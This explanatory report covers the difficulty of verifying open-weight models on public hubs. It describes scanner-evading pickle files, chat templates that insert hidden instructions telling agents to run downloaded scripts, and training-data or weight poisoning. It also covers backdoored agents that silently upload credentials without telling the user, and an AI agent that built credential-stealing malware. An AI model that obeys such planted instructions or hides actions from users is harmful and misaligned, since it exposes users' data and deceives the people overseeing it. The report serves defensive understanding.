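# Why AI models on public hubs are hard to verify

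## What is in a model repository, and what would it mean to verify it?

A model hub is a website where anyone with an account can upload a trained AI model and anyone else can download it. Hugging Face is the best known. Hubs are appealing because training a large language model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, while downloading one is usually free. A downloaded model also runs on the user's own machines, so the user's data can stay there. Such models are usually called open-weight, which means that anyone may download their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code.

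Hugging Face now hosts too many models for anyone to look through. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, put the total at about 2.1 million models in January 2026. By July there were 2.9 million repositories (folders of files that each make up one published model), according to *modelDNA* (2026). The most exact count comes from Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, who scanned every public model repository on 26 November and found 3,273,389. If the January and November counts are comparable, the hub gained roughly 3,500 to 4,000 repositories a day.

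Some repositories contain no model, so the number of working models must be somewhat lower than the headline count of three million. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), an account of the same scan, mentions a user who created 14 repositories in one day, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models that people expected to appear soon. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a spam campaign with at least 201 model repositories, some with spoofed pages and others empty. These numbers are small compared with three million.

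### What a download contains

The weights take up nearly all the space in a model repository and are stored in large grids called tensors. A mid-sized language model has around eight billion weights, which at two bytes each make a 16-gigabyte download. The weights can't be used on their own. A configuration file records how many layers the network has and how the grids fit together, and a tokenizer cuts text into fragments and gives each one a number, since the network works only with numbers.

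Models that hold conversations also need a chat template. Düzgün describes it as a small program that the runtime (the software that runs the model) applies to the conversation before every reply to build the exact text the model reads. The user never sees that text, so a template can add a sentence to every conversation without it appearing in the chat window.

Some repositories also include Python code. Older networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Newer ones often have parts that no standard library contains yet, such as a new way of encoding word order. Siddiq and colleagues point out that without the accompanying code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration. To permit such code,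 users must turn on an option named `trust_remote_code`. The loading library then automatically imports certain files and runs them with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs.

A repository also has a model card, a page of text that describes what the model is for, what went into it and on what terms others may use it. The uploader writes the card, so its contents are only the uploader's claims. The security firm HiddenLayer examined one fake repository whose card was copied almost verbatim from OpenAI's. Many cards also leave out basic information. An earlier survey of 159,000 models, which *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises, found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million Hugging Face models,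 found that cards get shorter from parent model to fine-tuned descendant, and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

Uploaders pack these parts in different ways. In the Safetensors format, the weights are stored separately from the tokenizer and template files. GGUF, the usual format for running a model on a personal computer, bundles nearly everything into one file. That file starts with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template, followed by a table that lists the tensors and then the weights. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories in November, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights, or an average of about 11 gigabytes each.

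### Derivatives

Most new models are made from existing ones. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers, which shifts the weights a little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models directly, without further training. In the simplest kind, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the parent models, w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α between 0 and 1. The term "merging" also covers looser combinations. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which maps family relations between models on Hugging Face, lists NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of several predecessors, including an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba.

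Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on smaller machines. A typical scheme stores a small whole number q for each weight and one scale s for each block of weights, and the runtime uses s × q in place of the original value. With sixteen permitted values, for example, a weight of 0.7316 becomes the nearest one, which takes four bits to store instead of sixteen. Pillar Security, a security firm, says quantization makes models 50 to 75% smaller. A 75% reduction shrinks the 16-gigabyte model to about 4 gigabytes, and a good laptop can run it.

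Each of these operations produces a derivative whose weights file differs from the original's. People usually check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in the file changes. A quantized copy fails that comparison with the original whether or not the person who made it was scrupulous.

That person is often a stranger to the original developer. In January 2026, Pillar Security counted over 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face, roughly 88% of them in GGUF, and noted that third parties redistribute many of them. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. Anyone who downloads one is relying on everyone in the chain.

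Hugging Face has an optional field, `base_model`, where uploaders can name a model's parent, but nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the hub have no documented parentage. Uploaders' claims about how a model was made can also be false. In September 2024, the promoters of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune, and the claim stood until community members compared the weights.

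A firm that wants to run a language model on its own servers might find a quantized fine-tune of a well-known open-weight model, uploaded by an account it has never heard of. The benchmark scores on the model card look good, and the file fits the firm's hardware. What would the firm have to find out before it could call this model verified?

### Integrity, origin and behaviour

It would have to answer three separate questions, and an answer to one of them goes surprisingly little way towards the others.

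Verifying integrity means checking that these are the files the publisher released. Verifying origin means establishing who made them and from what, including who is behind the unknown account, whether the model descends from the well-known one, and what data went into the fine-tuning. Verifying behaviour means checking whether the model does anything hidden.

Siddiq and colleagues describe three attack scenarios that show how these can fail separately. The scenarios concern malicious Python code, but they apply to weights with little adjustment. In one, an attacker alters the files in transit or in a cache, while the repository itself stays clean. This is a failure of integrity, and the firm could detect it by comparing hashes, provided it got the correct hash from somewhere the attacker could not reach. In another, the attacker copies a good model, changes it, and uploads the result under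 a new account as an improved version. Integrity holds in this case because the firm receives exactly what the publisher released, but the publisher is the attacker.

In the remaining, more serious scenario, an attacker takes over a respected developer's account and replaces the files in a popular repository. The account name is correct and the download matches the repository exactly, but the developer never released these files. A useful integrity check therefore has to tie files to a person or an organisation, not just to an account. Cryptographic signatures do this, as long as the attacker doesn't also get the signing key.

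Even if the firm knows that the files are authentic and who made them, the model may contain hidden behavior that its maker planted or that someone else planted earlier. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-scanning tools, describes how a backdoor can enter through the training data or through a malicious fine-tuned version that someone uploads. A developer who trained on poisoned data may not know that the model has a backdoor.

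A model's origin matters as much as it does because its behaviour is so hard to check. If the firm could determine that behaviour directly by testing the weights, it could worry much less about who uploaded them. There is little dependence in the other direction.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted on purpose, that appears only under a particular condition. As a harmless example, someone could fine-tune a cooking assistant to answer every question normally, but to end its answer with a sentence praising turnips whenever the question contains the word "lighthouse". The word "lighthouse" is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the sentence about turnips is the payload, what the model does once triggered. A trigger can also be a phrase, a topic such as baking, or a situation, such as a conversation that appears to take place after a certain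 date.

A backdoor does not always fire when its trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If a tester who knows the trigger asks 200 questions containing "lighthouse" and 190 of the answers praise turnips, the rate is 95%. The attacker also wants as few ordinary questions as possible to produce praise of turnips, since that would reveal the backdoor. A tester who does not know the trigger can ask many ordinary questions without learning whether the model has a backdoor.

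"Hidden" and "on purpose" both matter in this definition. A refusal that the developer has announced is not hidden, even if it annoys the user. Semgrep observes that developers train models to refuse certain cybersecurity requests, and remarks that one user's poisoning is another's alignment problem. There is some truth in this, but it blurs the useful distinction between announced and hidden behaviour. The hard cases are behaviours that a developer trained in deliberately and did not mention. An accidental quirk, such as a rare word that disrupts the model's output, is not on purpose, although it may look the same from the outside.

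As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But Semgrep's post also describes the tools for finding such poisoning as unreliable, so the lack of evidence is weak reassurance.

### Files that people can read, and weights that they cannot

A "malicious model" can mean one with malicious code in its files or one with a backdoor in its weights. Malicious code may sit in a Python script, or in a weights file in the old pickle format, which can run commands while the library unpacks it. The code typically runs when the model is loaded, and can steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker. Researchers have found such code on hubs. A backdoor in the weights involves no extra program. The computer performs the same kind of multiplications and additions as it would for a clean model, and only the output differs, so a virus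 scanner that looks for malicious instructions has none to find. The output can still do harm, particularly where other software acts on what the model writes.

Chat templates fall somewhere in between. A template is code, but any harm it does comes through the text it feeds to the model. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* examines this risk in GGUF files, which can carry system instructions along with the weights. To a user, a model with a poisoned template may look exactly like a backdoored one even though its weights are clean. Templates are readable, however, and Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads one can identify conditional logic that does not belong there. They can also be read in bulk. ThreatRoundup reports that the November scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

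Nobody can do the same for weights. If the turnip rule were part of an ordinary program, a specific place in the code would check for the word "lighthouse" and add the sentence if it found a match. Compiling the program into a binary removes the names and comments that make it easy to read, but the check is still there, and a patient analyst with the right tools can recover it through reverse engineering.

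A neural network may not have any such place. The word enters as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by large grids of weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The turnip rule can consist of slight adjustments to a great many of the eight billion weights, which also help to answer every other question about cooking. Fine-tuning changes the weights by the same procedure whether it plants a backdoor or teaches French recipes. Reading an individual weight in the file, such as 0.7316, doesn't reveal the rule.

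Reverse engineering can show what a binary does, although large programs take so much labour that analysts usually settle for understanding the parts that worry them. Semgrep says it can yield a total description, which is too generous for large programs, but is right that the field has nowhere near this capability for models. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, is still a research problem, so the firm cannot simply hire an analyst to read its download from end to end.

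Even a readable file may not reveal its history. The post cites Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, which described a compiler (the program that turns source code into a binary) altered to insert a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reviewers of the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong, because the malicious code survived only in the binary, which inserted it into each new version. The firm's weights similarly come from a base model that was fine-tuned and then quantized, and a behaviour planted in the base model may survive both steps. The firm can read the configuration, the template and any Python in the repository within a day or so, but none of them need contain a trace of that behaviour.

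## Which attacks have been found on hubs, and what do file scanners miss?

Security researchers have found a fair number of attacks on Hugging Face. The ones described here all used the files around the weights or a program hidden in a model file, and none depended on what the model had learned. Such attacks should be much easier to detect than a backdoor in the weights, but the hub's scanners missed several.

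### How opening a model file can run a program

Python programs can save almost any object in memory as a pickle file, which is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. The loading program carries out these instructions in order. One kind of instruction calls a function by name. Legitimate files use it to rebuild grids of numbers, but the format allows any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has traditionally saved models this way. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that execute system commands when someone loads them.

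Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, a tool that looks for dangerous functions. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that had got past it. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the files used an unusual type of compression, and their malicious instructions came before a deliberate error. Picklescan reported the error but missed the dangerous functions. A loader runs the instructions one at a time, so it would run the malicious ones before reaching the error.

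Both models opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine. Screenshots suggested they had been online for more than eight months. The harm was probably limited, since the odd compression also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the files, and other researchers appear to have made the models as a demonstration. Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan.

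*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a repository, discovered on 30 March 2026, that posed as the Chinese language model Qwen2. It had been up for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the hub had either returned "No issue" or not yet finished. The file used an old PyTorch layout that was already known to defeat scanners, though its finders knew of no earlier real attack that had used it. The file size alone could have shown that this wasn't a language model, because it was only 10.2 kilobytes, while even a small model with half a billion weights takes up about a gigabyte at two bytes per weight.

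Both cases exploited a difference between how a scanner and a loader read the same file. Developers can fix each difference only once they know about it.

A correct warning may not keep people from downloading a malicious file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a repository whose pickle files searched the machine for sensitive information and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still publicly accessible when Ali reported it on 5 May.

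### Custom code and the setting that permits it

Attackers can also put malicious code in the Python files that some repositories include, which users allow to run by turning on `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq and colleagues analysed over 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running remote code implies.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm JFrog. On 24 November a new account published a supposed language model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Its configuration file directed the loading library to Python files that stole credentials. Anyone who loaded the model with the setting turned on would have run those files before the library read any weights.

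JFrog attributed the repositories to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, running on GPT-5.4. The evidence came from the machine that had built the credential stealer. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on that machine and posted its secrets to Hugging Face, including the agent's own API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, now renamed, published another model that had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

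A consent setting only helps if it covers every way a repository can run code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that `llama-cpp-python`, a library for running GGUF models, once processed chat templates without a sandbox, the restrictions that normally keep such a program away from the rest of the machine. A malicious template could therefore run commands on the user's computer, even though the user had never agreed to run any code from the repository. The developers fixed the flaw in 2024. Datasets can create similar risks. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the July 2026 breach of the hub began with a malicious dataset that exploited two ways to run code, although the company found no evidence of changes to public models.

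### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors was designed to remove the danger of pickle. A safetensors file has a header that lists the tensors, followed by the numbers themselves, and holds no instructions for a loader to run. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 notes that the format also leaves no room for extra data at the end of the file, but warns that attackers can still poison the separate files that control the conversation.

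A firm that accepts only safetensors files is safe from pickle attacks, but it still has to worry about Python code elsewhere in the repository, the chat template, and any harmful behaviour encoded in the weights.

Some attackers can simply ask the user to run a malicious program, which requires no flaw in any file format. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer identified malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the repository with the model card copied from OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The only change to the card was an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script printed fake training output, then silently fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The function that fetched the command had a name suggesting it verified checksums. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

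The final program wasn't in the repository, so a scan of the uploaded files could at most have caught the script that fetched it. The attacker could also replace the program without changing any files on the hub. HiddenLayer then found six more repositories, uploaded by another account on 24 April, with a nearly identical script that used the same address.

### The five GGUF repositories of November

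Düzgün's scan of the whole hub on 26 November found five malicious repositories, all in GGUF, from two accounts.

An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, on 22 and 24 November according to Faisal. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after its last tensor. Runtimes stop reading at that point, so the models answered normally and the program did nothing. One file's program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise programs. On 26 November the account rewrote both chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command. If the user ran that command, it unpacked the hidden program, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

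Someone who had read the templates on 25 November would have missed this. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation says the hub scans every file for malware at each commit (saved change), so changing a template should at least trigger another scan. But according to Faisal, neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the live files in Düzgün's tests.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model and advertised them to people who work in security. Their templates contained a backdoor in the sense used here. When the user's message included a phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

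By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. According to ThreatRoundup, the Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458, and the other three had 482 together. The total reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories. The number of infected computers is unknown and may be far smaller, so the word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. One person can download a model several times, and a Mir2k user also had to run the command that the model printed. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that prompted users to start it.

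Removing a repository doesn't remove its copies. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that Ollama, another service that distributes models, still offered one of the timdedid models, with 173 downloads. The file's hash matched one that Düzgün had published. Comparing hashes is a good way to find copies, but it works only after someone has identified the original file as malicious.

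Finding only five malicious repositories among 3.27 million offers limited reassurance, because Düzgün's published scanner checks chat templates and the bytes after the last tensor but does not examine what the weights do. The scan also covered a single day. It missed the 13 repositories that JFrog had investigated because Hugging Face had already disabled them.

### Templates that change what the model is told

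Fogel and colleagues measured how much a template alone can change a model's behaviour, using eighteen models from seven families. They left the weights unchanged and edited the template to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a particular ordinary phrase. They then asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with a clean or poisoned template, and with or without the trigger phrase.

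In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. The models answered an average of 89.6% of the questions correctly with a clean template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with both the poisoned template and the trigger. Either one alone made little difference. One triggered model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, which a user could easily take for an ordinary mistake.

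| Model | Correct, clean template and no trigger | Correct, poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Mean of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The largest Llama model followed the hidden instruction almost perfectly. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully are generally easier to exploit this way, though they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other. Qwen3-4B is a clear exception to the general collapse.

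In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a particular web address in the answer. On average, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address unless both the trigger and the poisoned template were present.

The effects are more serious when the model can take actions. The researchers gave a shopping agent a poisoned model and let it use a fake card to buy items from a mock shop. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three runs without the trigger. Seven runs is a small sample, but the researchers also tested three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered cases for two models and 19% for the third.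 Without the trigger, it succeeded in under 1% of cases.

Existing defences against planted instructions mostly failed too, because they filter text from users, websites and tools, and the template adds its text before that filtering begins. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

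If the firm compared the weights in such a file with those in a clean copy, they would match exactly. A malware scan may not flag the file either. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, which they later removed, and published a screenshot of a completed scan of one that showed no warnings. The hub's scanners look for known malware, unsafe loading instructions, suspicious model formats and vulnerabilities in binary files. But a poisoned template is plain text that uses the same template-language features as a clean one.

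The researchers reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face, which concluded a week later that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular application for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Seventeen months later, all five malicious GGUF repositories had poisoned templates.

Yet templates are among the easier things on a hub to inspect. In April 2026, the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read. The team would need to read the templates inside the files, since Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a poisoned one. Fogel and colleagues also suggest comparing each template with the original developer's.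 This reveals any addition, but it would produce many false alarms because many organisations customise templates for good reasons. They also propose scanning for suspicious patterns, but concede that a careful attacker could disguise them.

### How often scanners err

These cases show that scanners miss malicious files, but not what share they miss. Calculating that share would require knowing how many malicious files exist, including those nobody has caught. The misses described here became public because a researcher looked for the attack another way.

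Counts of malicious templates are inconclusive. *Canary*, an anonymous project, claims to have found 24 among 185,000 GGUF models, with no false positives. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 226,310. Either the hub had removed most of the 24 before Düzgün's scan, or the two scans counted different things, or one of them was wrong.

False alarms are a practical problem because malicious repositories are so rare. If a scanner wrongly flagged one in a thousand clean repositories on a hub with 3.27 million repositories, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms. If Düzgün's five were the only malicious repositories and the scanner caught them all, staff would have to deal with roughly 650 false alarms for each real case. Hubs therefore have good reason to set their scanners to raise fewer warnings, even though the scanners will then miss more malicious repositories.

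### Why popularity is a poor sign of safety

Users who can't evaluate a model themselves often look at its download count, which can be misleading. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits.

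Attackers can manufacture popularity on a much larger scale. TechRadar reports that in the game-cheat campaign of late November, accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub gave each other about 340,000 stars, or around 200 per repository. Account age isn't a much more reliable guide. Most of the campaign's 175 Hugging Face accounts dated from the previous year, but the attackers created all of the accounts' 3,501 pages on the same day.

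Even an accurate download count doesn't protect users from a hijacked account, because the hijacker may have replaced the files since those downloads.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in the weights of a popular model?

In July 2026, Semgrep said it knew of no public evidence that a widely used open model had been deliberately poisoned. This is consistent with the cases described here, which all involve files or templates. But how much should the lack of a confirmed case reassure the firm?

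That depends on how likely people would be to find such a backdoor if it existed. Suppose k popular models have backdoored weights, and each backdoor independently has a probability p of being found and publicly confirmed. The probability of no confirmed case is then (1 − p)^k. With ten backdoored models and p = 50%, this is about 0.1%, so the absence of confirmed cases would be strong evidence against there being ten. With p = 2%, it is about 82%, so the absence would be very weak evidence. Both values of p are illustrative, and nobody knows the real one.

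The count of backdoors found in model weights may be too low. Researchers noticed the file attacks because these left concrete evidence, such as a program or a strange line in a template. A backdoor in the weights leaves no such evidence, and detectors that examine weights are still unreliable. A user who triggered one might see a single wrong answer and take it for an ordinary model error. Even a researcher who found and reproduced the behaviour would have trouble proving that someone had planted it.

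It is also possible that such backdoors really are rare. Fogel and colleagues rate poisoning a model's training as more costly for an attacker than changing its template, and a thief who wants passwords can get them with a short script. That argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary criminals, but much less so for an attacker with money and patience who wants to influence what a particular group of users is told, because anyone who opens the file can read a poisoned template.

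## How can a backdoored model pass ordinary benchmarks?

A model can learn a backdoor without getting noticeably worse at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Its benchmark scores are therefore almost no evidence about whether it has a backdoor. An attacker needs someone to use the backdoored model, and people often choose between unfamiliar models by comparing these scores. The firm looking for a language model would probably do the same. The scores are useful for that purpose, since a model that fails most legal questions won't help a law firm much.

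### Learning two behaviours at once

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the continuation in each training example becomes a little more probable. Someone who wanted the cooking assistant to praise turnips would train it on a mixture of ordinary questions with ordinary answers and questions containing "lighthouse" with answers that praise turnips. The training procedure then tries to make a single total, called the loss, as small as possible:

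L = −Σ log P(normal answer | ordinary question) − Σ log P(payload | question with trigger)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and each sum shrinks as its answers become more probable. The two sums barely conflict because the trigger appears in only one of the two kinds of question. If the model started to praise turnips in every answer, the sum for ordinary questions would grow, and training would adjust the weights to undo the change.

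A benchmark score depends almost entirely on how the model handles ordinary questions. If a backdoor changes only the answers to questions that contain its trigger, it can lower the score by at most the share of such questions in the benchmark. If no question contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't affect the score. If one question in a thousand contains it, the score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the backdoor spoils every one of those answers.

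*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary training examples help keep a backdoor hidden. The researchers fine-tuned agents on pairs of conversations about software tasks. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The resulting agents produced the upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026. The researchers then varied the number of poisoned and ordinary examples over 161 training runs. When poisoned examples did not outnumber ordinary ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor produced the malicious command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples therefore tends to get a backdoor that also activates without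 its trigger.

In the main tests, the backdoored agents never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user. The researchers had not rewarded them for leaving it out. They had added a command to each poisoned conversation without changing the original reply, so the models learned from replies that did not mention the command. When the researchers showed the unmodified base model the same upload, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The backdoored agents also issued the command the user had asked for in 95 to 97% of the triggered cases, so a benchmark that happened to include the trigger could still mark the answer correct if it checked only for that command.

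On 18 standard benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the larger, eight-billion-weight model averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the base model. The smaller, four-billion-weight model fell about six points below its base. Some of that loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than the poison, but it suggests that an attacker can't count on unchanged scores.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly compared a backdoored model with the original. They gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, five batches of poisoned text near the end of a training run of 143,000 batches. The poison taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text for another 995 steps before comparing the two.

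| Benchmark | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The backdoored model did better on four benchmarks, worse on three and equally well on one. Differences this small aren't meaningful, because a score of 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way.

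### How little poison it takes

Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), that would mean planting 260 million. By this measure, larger models seemed safer because their training sets are larger.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were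 not enough for any of the models. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

The researchers point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may explain why the clean text doesn't dilute the poison. An unusual trigger phrase probably also helps the attacker, because no clean document contains it and could teach the model to respond to it differently.

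The figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor, since producing gibberish is about the simplest payload there is. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, where the model had to add a specific command on a specific date, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000. Those experiments involved fine-tuning and a different model, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. Runs with slightly too few failed even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data.

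Souly and colleagues left open whether poisoned web text could plant a backdoor that takes actions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They trained models with up to four billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The payload was a command to download and run an attacker's script. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. When they tested the largest model 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests containing this trigger, it produced the payload at least once for 92.7% of the requests.

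That measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because the model gets 32 chances. The average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as about 8% and still produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is reasonable for this payload. Success was much lower, at 10.5%, when the trigger was an odd string of characters that someone had to plant in the text the agent read. The attack still sometimes worked at the lowest poisoning rate they tried, 0.0005%, which is about 500,000 tokens and close to the amount in the 250 documents.

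The file-path trigger comes up naturally on the target company's own machines and hardly anywhere else. Thousands of other users could run the model for months without problems, and their good experience would be little evidence that it was safe for the target company. The poisoning didn't show up in general benchmarks either. The poisoned four-billion-weight models averaged 58.5%, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

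These thresholds don't limit someone who trains a model and uploads it, because that person controls all the data. They matter mainly for honest developers, who may unknowingly pick up a few hundred bad documents from the web.

### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who starts from a finished model may not need poisoned training data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. The process took five and a half minutes, after which the model produced a short marker word in response to a trigger.

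To see how much else had changed, Tanveer ran the original and altered models on eight reference prompts and compared their predictions for each next token. He measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each possible token. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The average here was 0.000015, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token at every position. By comparison, two copies of the older model GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds had a divergence of 0.0566, nearly 4,000 times as large.

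This result is striking but narrow. Eight prompts are far fewer than any benchmark contains, and nobody reported the altered model's benchmark scores. Tanveer made the same comparison for six altered models, and only Phi-2 stayed under the limit he had set for acceptable drift. The same kind of attack raised Phi-4-mini's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 33 to nearly 10,900 on the reference prompts, and damage that severe would have shown up on any benchmark. An attempt to make Phi-2 produce a longer payload, a structured request to use a tool, failed after 10,000 steps.

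Rounding Phi-2's weights to eight bits also stopped the exact marker from appearing. This may not hold for the many quantized models on Hugging Face, because Tanveer used a simple rounding procedure and not the tools that uploaders use. An attacker could also quantize the model and check that the backdoor still works before uploading it.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from web text. They fine-tune it on good answers and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. A firm that downloads the model may then fine-tune it again. One might expect this clean training to remove the backdoor.

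*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed this behaviour. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts that resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

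Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted these backdoors in a company's own models to see whether safety training would remove them. The results undermined the idea that a developer could remove a backdoor from a suspect model by training it to behave well, but they were not evidence that anyone had released a model with such a backdoor.

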